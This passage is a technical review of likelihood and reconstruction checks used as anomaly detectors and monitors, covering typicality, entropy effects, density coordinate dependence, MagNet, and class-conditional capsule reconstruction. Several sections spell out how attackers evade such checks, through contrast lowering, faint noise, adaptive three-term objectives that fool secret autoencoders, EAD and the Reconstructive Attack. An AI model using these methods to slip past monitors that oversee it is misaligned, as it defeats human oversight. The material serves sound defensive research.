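A model's *typical set* contains the inputs whose log density is close to the average for samples from the model, and nearly all of those samples fall in it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that images of house numbers have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set. They pointed out that images drawn from this model never look like house numbers.

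A rough calculation from the 2018 results suggests that the model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gives house numbers almost no probability in total, even though it rates an individual house number as more probable than an individual photograph. A Glow trained on house numbers needs 2.057 bits per colour value to describe them, which suggests that there are at most about 2^(2.057 × 3,072) such images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each one a probability of about 2^(−2.389 × 3,072), so their total probability is at most about 2^(−1,020). The total is this small because there are far fewer possible house numbers than photographs. More training doesn't help because taking all the probability away from house numbers would leave the model almost nothing extra to give to photographs.

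### Contrast, simplicity and entropy

Typicality explains how a foreign image can have a high density without ever appearing among samples. It doesn't explain why house numbers in particular have one. In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated log p by a quadratic function around the average image. If two datasets have the same average image, the foreign set's mean log likelihood exceeds the normal set's by about

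½ Tr[H(Σ_foreign − Σ_normal)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p, the Σs are the covariance matrices of the pixel values, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The researchers worked this out for a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. In that version, the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood whatever the network's weights. House numbers vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs in all three colour channels, and the two datasets have similar average images.

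The analysis predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey will raise an image's likelihood, and this happened with both photographs and house numbers. An attacker could therefore make an image look more normal to a likelihood check by lowering its contrast. However, the analysis uses a crude quadratic approximation and doesn't fully explain the results for ordinary Glow. In that model, the codes of house numbers were slightly less probable than those of photographs, and the volume term gave house numbers their higher likelihood.

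Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general explanation. If Q is the distribution of the foreign images and P_θ is the model, the average log likelihood of the foreign images is

−KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

The divergence KL(Q‖P_θ) measures how badly the model fits the foreign images, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy H(Q) measures how varied those images are among themselves. Low entropy raises the likelihood and can outweigh a large divergence. In the 2018 results, house numbers took 2.389 bits per colour value under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under their own, so their divergence from the CIFAR-10 model is at least 0.33 bits per colour value, but their low entropy outweighs this divergence. Images of a single colour are an extreme case because they have almost no entropy.

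Kim and Yoon tested this explanation by adding noise to the images of house numbers, which raises their entropy. Detection went from almost always wrong to almost perfect once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, apparently with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Noise this faint hardly changes what a picture shows, so the likelihood must depend heavily on fine-grained irregularity.

Another proposed cause is the shape of the code distribution. A standard Gaussian has one peak, while data such as clothing form separate clusters, so a flow has to stretch one cluster of codes over several clusters of images and may assign high likelihood to the gaps between them. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) showed this with two clusters of points in a plane. Foreign points between the clusters had an average log likelihood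 of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of normal points. When the code distribution had two peaks, the foreign points' average fell to −40.11. The same change greatly lowered the likelihood of digits under models trained on trousers and sneakers. But models with one peak gave digits a high likelihood even when they were trained on trousers alone, so gaps between clusters can't be the whole cause.

### A faulty model or a faulty test

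These explanations leave open whether a better density model would solve the problem. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to misestimation, meaning that the trained models give the wrong densities. They assume that the relevant unfamiliar images never occur in the distribution of normal images. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Trained models do not, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem agree that poor fit may be part of the problem.

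Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions matter. Intuitively, some foreign distribution always lies inside the region that a check accepts. Needing such assumptions is a minor limitation if anomalies come from a broken camera, but a more serious one if they come from an attacker, who can choose the distribution.

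Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even exact densities would not be enough, because densities depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a machine cuts square tiles whose sides are spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. Measured by side length, all tiles have the same density. Measured by area, the largest tiles have a third of the density of the smallest, although the tiles are the same. In general, if an invertible function f re-encodes the data, the new density is

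p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how someone encodes it, so Le Lan and Dinh require a detector with unlimited data to give the same answer after any continuous invertible re-encoding. Density thresholds break this rule completely. Let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, x_D, and replace that one with

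z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(t)/s(t) dt

where t runs over values of the last coordinate and the others stay fixed. The stretching factor is p/s, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. Re-encoding a single coordinate can therefore produce any ranking of inputs at all. A second proof shows that a re-encoding can leave the overall distribution exactly as it was and still swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly. Typicality tests fail in the same way, since they also rely on densities.

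In one example, nearly all pixels of an image are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels are spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' region, so black and white have the same density. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a perfect density model would flag one particular dark grey, which is even rarer.

Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely choose encodings to mislead a detector, but argue that the usual ones, such as pixel values after a camera's processing and downsampling, are also arbitrary. The way a program splits words into tokens has a similar effect for text, which matters for filters that reject text that a language model rates as improbable. Le Lan and Dinh also object to Zhang and colleagues' assumption, because even slight noise makes every image possible under the normal distribution.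 This objection seems weak for house numbers. If the noise is very faint, the true density of a house number among photographs should still be extremely low, so misestimation probably contributes to the CIFAR-10 result. A perfect model would fix that case, but density would still not be a dependable measure of strangeness in general.

### Repairs and their side effects

The typicality test flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. It measures how far the average log likelihood of a batch of inputs is from the training average. At a false positive rate of about 1%, Nalisnick and colleagues detected 42% of batches of two house-number images with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and every batch of ten. But in some cases larger batches hardly helped. With CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, the test detected only about 20% of batches of 150. A Glow model trained on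 faces gave CIFAR photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces, so the test could not reliably detect them.

In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) replace the single likelihood with many likelihoods for different parts of the input. Their test also judges a whole batch at a time, but a monitor would rarely receive its manipulated inputs in batches.

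Likelihood ratios compare the model p with a second, background model r and flag inputs for which log p(x) − log r(x) is low. Re-encoding the data divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show, the entropy cancels too, and the average becomes

KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P_θ)

where R is the background model's distribution. The method thus answers both the entropy problem and Le Lan and Dinh's objection, but someone has to choose the background model, and that choice is an assumption about what anomalies look like. Complexity corrections use an image compressor such as PNG as the background model, so a simple image no longer gets credit for being simple.

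Kim and Yoon compared several repairs on one flow model, judging each image separately. The table shows the AUROC for five of their ten dataset pairs, with the normal dataset named first. The last two rows show results for their own method.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, faces | Clothing, digits | SVHN, CIFAR-10 | Digits, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.979 |
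| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.087 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.341 |
| Entropy correction | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each of the older repairs partly fixes the CIFAR-10 result but worsens another. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports the same trade-off for a variational autoencoder trained on clothing. A complexity correction raised its AUROC for digits from 0.165 to 0.932 but lowered it for pure noise from 1.000 to 0.490. Likelihood regret, which briefly retrains the model on each input and measures how much the likelihood rises, reached 0.961 for digits and at least 0.992 for each of the seven other unfamiliar datasets. However, retraining for every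 input takes a lot of computation.

Kim and Yoon's entropy correction adds noise to the input before the flow computes the likelihood. It uses features from an existing image classifier to find the training image most similar to the input. The less similar the two are, the more noise it adds, so unfamiliar images gain entropy and lose likelihood. The results are excellent, but the similarity score alone does at least as well in all five pairs. A variant that discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise also matched the full method. In these tests, the flow mostly measures how much noise the method added.

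To test whether the flow can contribute anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the similarities with random numbers that separate the two groups only moderately. With house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 as foreign, the AUROC rose from 0.759 for these numbers alone to 0.816 when they were combined with the flow's likelihood. But the plain likelihood reaches 0.997 on this pair, so the correction made a nearly perfect score much worse.

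Ding and colleagues instead changed the coordinates by training a diffusion model to estimate the density of features from an existing image encoder. They used ImageNet for the normal images and four other collections for the foreign ones. The average AUROC was 0.638 with an encoder called MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINOv2. This wide variation fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument that a density is only as meaningful as its coordinates. The density model itself adds little, since the distance to the nearest training examples in the same features gave 0.666, 0.873 and 0.931. Even with DINOv2, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images misses about 32% of foreign ones, and a 5% false positive rate would be too high for most monitors.

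*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests a flow's codes instead of the likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 lies √3,072 units from the origin, so its density is typical even though no random draw looks like that. The method tests whether the numbers in a code are spread like draws from a Gaussian and whether neighbouring numbers are unrelated, and this point fails both tests. The method outperformed plain likelihood, typicality and a related method in the paper's comparisons between datasets, and its threshold is set from normal data alone. But Le Lan and Dinh's second proof applies here too. A flow can turn normal data into a perfect Gaussian and still send a particular anomaly to an ordinary-looking code, so the method depends on trained flows not doing this.

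Bomatter and colleagues also warn about how researchers prepare images. An earlier detector separated CIFAR-10 photographs from faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others. When they shrank the higher-resolution images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502. The detector was apparently detecting the blur caused by enlarging.

### From likelihood to reconstruction error

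A *variational autoencoder* connects the two kinds of score. Its encoder turns an input x into a distribution q(z|x) over possible codes instead of a single code, and its decoder gives a distribution p(x|z) over inputs for each code. Computing the exact likelihood is impractical, so training maximises a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

The average E is over codes drawn from q(z|x), and p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance σ² centred on the copy d(z), then log p(x|z) equals −‖x − d(z)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The first term of the bound is then a negative multiple of the squared reconstruction error, apart from that constant. The second term penalises unusual codes.

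An ordinary reconstruction check uses only the first term of the bound, so it misses some anomalies that the full bound would catch. For instance, it accepts the point (100, 100) from the diagonal example. In a variational autoencoder with suitably scaled codes, the second term would penalise that point's extreme code by about 59,000 nats. Denouden and colleagues' combined score works similarly.

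Reconstruction checks also favour simple images. Yoon and colleagues' plain autoencoder copied house numbers and grey images too well, much as Glow gave them high likelihoods. For a linear autoencoder, write an image as m + v, where m is the average training image, which the autoencoder copies perfectly. The reconstruction error is the squared length of the part of v perpendicular to the subspace onto which the autoencoder projects. Halving the contrast changes the image to m + v/2 and cuts the error to a quarter. An attacker who can lower an image's contrast without losing the manipulation's effect on the monitor can therefore hide much of the manipulation from the check.

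Reconstruction checks can also use a form of typicality test. An autoencoder with a small code discards some detail from every normal image, so normal errors cluster around a value above zero, and an error far below that value is suspicious too. A second threshold for errors that are too low would have caught the artificial image that Bouman and Heskes' autoencoder copied far better than any training image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) combines reconstruction error and typicality in one score. The second threshold would probably do little against an attacker, who could add faint noise to the image to raise its error to a normal level.

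Le Lan and Dinh's proofs concern densities, so they don't apply directly to reconstruction errors. But reconstruction errors are distances, which also depend on coordinates. That is why the medical results changed when researchers switched from pixels to features. Reconstruction error has no counterpart to the volume term, which raised the likelihood of house numbers in ordinary Glow. This gives little assurance that it avoids the reversal, since Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in flows where that term was constant.

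Using the full bound doesn't solve the problem either, because variational autoencoders were among the models that rated images of house numbers as more probable than photographs. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Škvára and colleagues found in 2018 that using the reconstruction term alone worked well only when they could tune the model's settings on known anomalies.

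## MagNet: an autoencoder guarding an image classifier

In security research, reconstruction checks began as a defence for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described a forerunner in an appendix to *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They attached a decoder to a classifier of MNIST digits, gave it the classifier's score for each digit along with a short code, and measured how much each reconstruction differed from the original image. Manipulated images had larger errors than normal ones, and using the error to tell them apart gave an AUROC of 0.962.

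Meng and Chen built the idea into a complete defence, MagNet, which they published in 2017. By the end of 2018, other researchers had defeated it with two attacks, only one of which was designed to target it.

### Detectors and a reformer

Meng and Chen give two reasons why a classifier mislabels a manipulated image. The image may lie far from the manifold of normal images, where the classifier should refuse to answer but can't. Or it may lie just outside the manifold, where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet has a component for each case. *Detectors* use autoencoders to reject images far from the manifold, and an alarm from any one detector is enough to reject an image. A *reformer*, also an autoencoder, replaces every image that passes with its reconstruction, which the classifier then labels. The reformer is a form of purification. MagNet uses only the classifier's final output,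 so an engineer can add it to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier.

One kind of detector applies a threshold to the reconstruction error. It misses manipulated images that the autoencoder copies well, so Meng and Chen added another kind, which compares the classifier's output before and after reconstruction. Let P be the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels of the original image, and Q the probabilities it gives for the copy. The detector computes the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between them:

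JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ)

The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives an original image a 90% probability of being harmless. The divergence is about 0.0005 if the copy gets 88%, and about 0.28 if it gets 20%. A normal image and its copy should get nearly the same label probabilities. But when an image's label depends on a delicate perturbation, a slightly inexact copy may get a different label, even if the two images look alike.

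When a classifier is very confident, the divergence can be tiny even if its raw scores for the original and the copy differ a lot. The classifier gives each label one such score, called a *logit* lᵢ, and makes the label's probability proportional to exp(lᵢ). If the logits for two labels are 20 and 0 for the original and 10 and 0 for the copy, the first label has a probability of almost exactly 1 in both cases, and the divergence is only about 0.00002. Meng and Chen therefore divide all logits by a *temperature* T before the conversion. With T = 10, the first label's probability becomes 88% for the original and 73% for the copy, and the divergence rises to about 0.018.

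Their last component is randomness. Cryptography keeps messages safe by drawing a secret key from a very large set, and Meng and Chen wanted something similar for defences. They proposed to train many autoencoders and pick one at random for each session, or even for each image. To make the autoencoders differ, they trained them together on the loss

L(x) = Σᵢ MSE(x, aeᵢ(x)) − α Σᵢ MSE(aeᵢ(x), ā(x))

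where MSE is the mean squared error and ā(x) is the average of all the copies. The part before the minus sign keeps the copies accurate, and the part after it rewards autoencoders whose copies differ from the average. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

The autoencoders were tiny and barely compressed their inputs. One of the two for MNIST turned a digit's 784 pixels into 588 numbers, and the CIFAR-10 design had no layer that shrinks the image. Meng and Chen trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoders to remove added noise, which discourages plain copying, but their codes were still far wider than anomaly detection theory recommends.

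### The reported results

The hardest test in the paper was an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which uses optimisation to find a very small change that makes the classifier choose a wrong label. Its three versions minimise the overall length of the change (L2), the largest change to any pixel (L∞) or the number of changed pixels (L0). DeepFool, also in the comparison, moves an image step by step towards the nearest point where its label changes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on manipulated images.

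| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini, L2 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini, L∞ | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini, L0 | 0.0% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |

Meng and Chen counted a manipulated image as handled correctly if a detector rejected it or if the classifier labelled its reconstruction correctly, so these numbers are not detection rates. How much each component contributed depended on the attack's *confidence* setting, usually written κ, which determines how strongly the classifier must favour the wrong label before the attack stops. The reformer usually undid the small changes made at low confidence, and the detectors usually caught the large changes made at high confidence. At settings in between, neither component worked at its best, and accuracy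 on CIFAR-10 dipped, though it stayed above 80% against the L2 version of the attack. Meng and Chen called this dip a window of opportunity for the attacker.

MagNet slightly lowered the classifier's accuracy on normal images, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-10 version were guarding a monitor, though, it would raise many false alarms. Meng and Chen allowed its reconstruction-error detector to flag 0.5% of normal images and each of its two divergence detectors to flag 1%, so together they could flag up to 2.5%, or 25,000 per million.

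The best results also came from MNIST, and results on MNIST may not hold on other datasets. Carlini and Wagner audited ten detectors and found that Hendrycks and Gimpel's main detector, which did not use reconstruction, relied on an artefact of MNIST and did not work on CIFAR-10.

### The attacker Meng and Chen had in mind

In all of these tests, the attacker knew the classifier completely but did not know about MagNet. Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could stop a white-box attacker. They pointed out that such an attacker can treat the reformer and the classifier as one larger classifier and use the usual attacks on it. When they ran the Carlini attack on this combination, every manipulated image fooled it.

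They did claim protection against a grey-box attacker, who knows everything about the defense except the autoencoders' parameters. To test this, they trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, produced manipulated images against one of them and tried these images on all eight. Accuracy was about 0% when the defender used the autoencoder the images were made against, and between 90% and 94% when it used any of the others. When the defender picked one of the eight at random, accuracy was about 81%, as expected if the attacker guesses right one time in eight.

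This was a weak test of the claim. The attack could handle only one network, so Meng and Chen removed the detectors and tested the reformer alone. They also set the confidence to zero, which produces images that barely fool the autoencoder they were made for. They assumed that no attacker could feasibly fool all the autoencoders at once, but acknowledged that their good results might mean only that existing attacks were not strong enough.

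### An objective with three terms

Meng and Chen presented MagNet at a conference that ended on 3 November 2017. Later that month came Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, with an attack on the complete defence under the grey-box conditions that Meng and Chen had set. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16, and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

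‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_label(x′) + d · ℓ_detect(x′)

The opening term keeps the change small. The label term is

ℓ_label(x′) = Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ᵧ Zᵢ(Rⱼ(x′)) − Zᵧ(Rⱼ(x′)), −κ )

Here Rⱼ is the attacker's j-th reformer, Zᵢ is the classifier's logit for label i, and y is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The term falls as the wrong label gains on its strongest competitor, and it stops falling once the wrong label leads by κ on every reformer's copy. The detector term is

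ℓ_detect(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − tⱼ, 0 )

where Dⱼ is the score of the attacker's j-th detector and tⱼ is its threshold. It is positive while any detector would flag the image and zero once all of them stay silent. The constants c and d set the weight of the two terms, and the attack finds suitable values by binary search. Together the terms express the three conditions of an adaptive attack, except that this attack looks for the smallest successful change instead of accepting any change within a fixed budget.

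Carlini and Wagner added safety margins so that the images would also work on the defender's autoencoders. They set κ to 1 and set their own thresholds so low that 1% of normal images would exceed them, assuming that the real defender would reject only 0.1%. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They did not tune these settings and expected that tuning would make the changes even smaller.

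| | Success rate | Mean length of change, no defence | Mean length of change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

With MagNet in place, the attacker thus had to make changes 37% longer on MNIST and 50% longer on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.45 amounts to about 2 steps per colour value on the scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. The attack's task was also harder than in the attacks Meng and Chen had tested, because it had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label instead of any wrong label.

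### Why the detector did not stop it

A reconstruction-error detector consists of ordinary neural-network operations followed by a distance calculation. An attacker with a copy of it can therefore compute how its score responds to a small change in each pixel, just as with the classifier. Gradient descent can then lower the score and change the label at the same time. A small change can achieve both, even if the two aims partly conflict, because an image has thousands of values to adjust and the defence adds only a few conditions. Normal images also have some reconstruction error, so the detector's threshold must be above zero, and the attacker only has to get the score below that threshold.

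The diagonal autoencoder from the discussion of anomaly detection shows how easy this can be. It replaces both coordinates with their average, and its error is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Suppose a monitor flags any input whose first coordinate exceeds 0.5, the check has a threshold of 0.001, and the attacker starts from (0.6, 0.6).

| What the attacker has to beat | Altered input | Reconstruction error | Length of change |
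|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor only | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.0025 | 0.100 |
| The monitor and the check | (0.5, 0.563) | 0.001 | 0.107 |
| The check and a monitor that reads the copy | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.141 |

An attacker who ignores the check triggers it, but one who accounts for it can pass by also moving the second coordinate slightly, which makes the change only 7% longer. Giving the monitor the reconstructed copy of the input, as MagNet's reformer does, makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

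A reformer can even strengthen the manipulation. Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a defence that uses a different kind of generative network to restore manipulated images. After their attack, the altered images differed from the originals by 4.3 on average and the "restored" ones by 5.8. The network had made faint added lines more pronounced.

### Why secret parameters did not help

In Meng and Chen's own experiment, images made to fool one autoencoder rarely fooled another. But their attack stopped as soon as it had fooled a single autoencoder, so it could exploit that network's peculiarities. An image that has to fool 32 autoencoders by a margin must exploit something they have in common. The defender's autoencoders probably share it too, because they learned the same task from the same kind of data.

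The comparison with cryptography also fails here, because an autoencoder that is almost the same as the defender's gives almost the same errors, while an almost correct key decrypts nothing. Adding more autoencoders doesn't help much if they all behave alike, and they can't behave very differently as long as each has to copy normal images accurately.

The attack depended on some knowledge that a monitor's operator might be able to withhold. Carlini and Wagner knew the classifier's parameters, as Meng and Chen's rules allowed, and both datasets are public. Someone attacking a private monitor would have to approximate the classifier as well and might have only roughly similar data. That would make the attack harder, but Carlini and Wagner note that manipulated images often transfer even between models trained on different datasets.

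### An attack that ignored MagNet

For a short time it was still possible to think that MagNet stopped attackers who did not know about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, showed that it often failed to do even that. They used an existing attack called EAD, which minimises

c · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖₂² + β‖x′ − x‖₁

Here f is the loss that produces the wrong label. With β = 0, this is the L2 version of the Carlini attack. The last term adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, which favours altering a few pixels strongly over many pixels slightly. At each step, the attack resets every pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and reduces all other changes by β.

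Lu and colleagues made the images to fool the unprotected classifier, then tested them on MagNet. At the best settings, 90% of the EAD images got past MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the L2 attack. The EAD images were changed more, as measured by L2 distance, but still looked much like the originals. They got past MagNet most often at middling confidence, in the dip that Meng and Chen had noticed.

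Lu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to removing changes that contribute nothing to it. This explains why the attack is strong better than it explains why MagNet's autoencoders fail to expose or undo it. The autoencoders are probably good at removing faint noise spread over the whole image but tend to keep a few strong marks as if they were part of the picture. Meng and Chen's results already hinted at this weakness. Of the three versions of the Carlini attack, MagNet did worst against L0, which also alters few pixels.

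Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen MagNet, partly on Meng's advice. They added divergence detectors to the MNIST version, which had none, and enlarged the autoencoders' layers from 3 filters to 256. The table gives EAD's highest success rate against each version.

| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| With divergence detectors added | 55.6% | already included |
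| With larger autoencoders | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| With both | 66.3% | already included |

Comparing the classifier's output before and after reconstruction helped considerably, although it lowered accuracy on normal digits from 99.1% to 97.8%. The larger autoencoders strengthened the defence against the L2 attack but weakened it against EAD, so a developer who tested only the L2 attack would have mistaken the change for an overall improvement.

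Lu and colleagues report results for the best of many settings of β and confidence. A truly oblivious attacker would not know which setting to use, though one who can try repeatedly could find out. Lu and colleagues also had to train MagNet themselves and could not reproduce Meng and Chen's strong results. On CIFAR-10, their version handled only 48% of L2 attacks correctly at the worst confidence setting, compared with more than 80% in the original paper. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well each team trained the autoencoders.

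### MagNet as a baseline

MagNet now serves mainly as a baseline for new detectors, and it usually does badly. In *KoALA*, Li and Shoukry (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 2/255 per colour value. It detected 72% of images from the Carlini attack and 55% from the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes all pixels in a single step. It detected none from *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps and is the standard attack in this field.

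*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tested MagNet against 13 kinds of manipulation on the same dataset. Its accuracy at telling normal from manipulated images ranged from 44% to 81%, where guessing gives 50%, and was below 60% for ten of the 13. Its best result was against PGD, the attack it missed completely in Li and Shoukry's test. When Kaul and colleagues replaced the classifier with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, MagNet's *F1 score* for PGD fell from 0.78 to 0.01. This score combines precision and detection rate, and 0.01 means that MagNet flagged almost none of the manipulated images.

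MagNet did not do much better on larger, more varied images. In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) retrained its autoencoders on ImageNet to protect models that describe images in words. Its accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, where 0.5 is again chance. *TopoReformer* (2025), which presents a newer defence for models that read text in images, lists MagNet among earlier methods that small L1 changes can bypass.

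These comparisons may be somewhat unfair to MagNet. The researchers who ran them were promoting their own detectors and had little reason to tune a rival. Detection scores also don't measure the contribution of the reformer, which Meng and Chen relied on to handle small changes. But the comparisons used standard attacks that weren't designed to evade MagNet, and it would probably have scored even lower against attacks that were.

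## Reconstruction tied to the predicted class

A group at Google Brain designed a check that rebuilds an image using the label the classifier gave it, which MagNet's autoencoders do not use. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) introduced the idea, and *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) developed it and tested it more fully. The decoder rebuilds the image only from the features that the classifier computed for the class it chose. If an attacker alters a picture of a 4 so that the classifier calls it a 9, the rebuilt image should look like a 9, and the difference between it and the altered picture should expose the attack.

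### Judging the input and the verdict together

Suppose an input consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful inputs and 0 for harmless ones, and the second can be anything between 0 and 1. An attacker discovers that the monitor wrongly judges the input (1, 0.37) harmless. An ordinary autoencoder trained on both kinds of input copies it perfectly, because it is a normal harmful input. But a decoder for the class "harmless" can only produce points whose first number is 0, so its best copy is (0, 0.37), which is a distance of 1 from the input. If the monitor had correctly judged the input harmful, the decoder for that class would have copied it perfectly. If the check flags distances above 0.2, the attacker would have to lower the first number to 0.2 to pass, and that number is what makes the input harmful.

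The check can therefore work even when manipulated inputs lie on the data manifold, as Frosst and colleagues point out. It can also catch mistakes on unmanipulated inputs. In Qin and colleagues' tests on unaltered MNIST digits, the classifier mislabelled 0.6% of the images. The check flagged about two thirds of these, leaving 0.2% of the images both mislabelled and unflagged.

The triangle inequality shows what an attacker needs. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, r the copy of x′ made for the wrong class, ρ the length of the attacker's change and θ the threshold. If x′ passes the check, then

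‖x − r‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − r‖ ≤ ρ + θ

So an attack can succeed only if the decoder can produce, for the wrong class, an image within ρ + θ of the original. This protects the classifier if the threshold is low and the decoder for 9s can produce only 9s. Training doesn't guarantee the second condition, because it pairs each image with its correct class and so never penalises the decoder for drawing a good 4 from the features for a 9.

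In an early example from Frosst and colleagues, an attack caused a 6 and a 9 to be classified as "1", and their copies looked more like a 1. In another set, the copies of attacked digits resembled no class. Such copies still raise the reconstruction error, but they show that the decoder does not simply draw a typical member of the predicted class.

### Capsules and thresholds

The classifier is a *capsule network*, in which small groups of units called capsules output vectors instead of single numbers. The last layer has one capsule per class. The length of a capsule's vector indicates how strongly the network favours that class, and its direction describes the example's appearance, such as its slant. To reconstruct the input, the system sets every vector except the predicted class's to zero and passes the result to a decoder.

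Qin and colleagues compared this design with two ordinary convolutional networks of the same size. One divides its last hidden layer into groups of units, one for each class, and rebuilds the image from the predicted class's group. The other rebuilds the image from the whole layer, regardless of the predicted class.

They set the threshold so that the check flagged 5% of normal validation images, which is too many false positives for most monitors. Their main measure is the *undetected rate*, the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the check. This rate can be low because the check works or because the classifier is hard to fool, so it is not the same as one minus the detection rate.

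### The Reconstructive Attack

To test the check against an attacker who knows everything about it, Qin and colleagues devised the *Reconstructive Attack*, which alternates between two updates to the perturbation δ:

δ ← clip(δ + cβ · sign ∇ℓ(f(x + δ), y))

δ ← clip(δ − c(1 − β) · sign ∇‖r(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖)

The upper update raises the classifier's loss ℓ for the correct label y, which moves the image towards a wrong label. The lower update reduces the distance between the altered image and its reconstruction r(x + δ) for the class the classifier now predicts. The constant c sets the step size, β balances the two aims, and "clip" limits how much each pixel can change. The researchers tuned β separately for each network and dataset. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label can also combine both aims in a single loss, but the researchers found alternating steps more effective.

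The table shows results for the capsule network on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). The ordinary attack is PGD, which is not designed to evade the reconstruction check.

| Dataset and aim | PGD, classifier fooled | PGD, undetected | Reconstructive, classifier fooled | Reconstructive, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, chosen label | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
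| MNIST, any wrong label | 99% | 0% | 88.1% | 37.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, chosen label | 55% | 10% | 53.7% | 29.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, any wrong label | 87% | 51% | 84.9% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, chosen label | 84% | 46% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| SVHN, any wrong label | 99% | 68% | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the Reconstructive Attack fools the check but changes the label much less often than an ordinary attack does. The drop in label changes is clearly large only on MNIST. On images of clothing and house numbers, avoiding the check lowered the attacker's success rate by at most about two percentage points. The check protected house numbers poorly even against attacks that ignored it. The Carlini attack, for example, had an undetected rate of 90% or more. The researchers attribute this to the check's use of pixel distance, which is a poorer guide to visual similarity in colour images.

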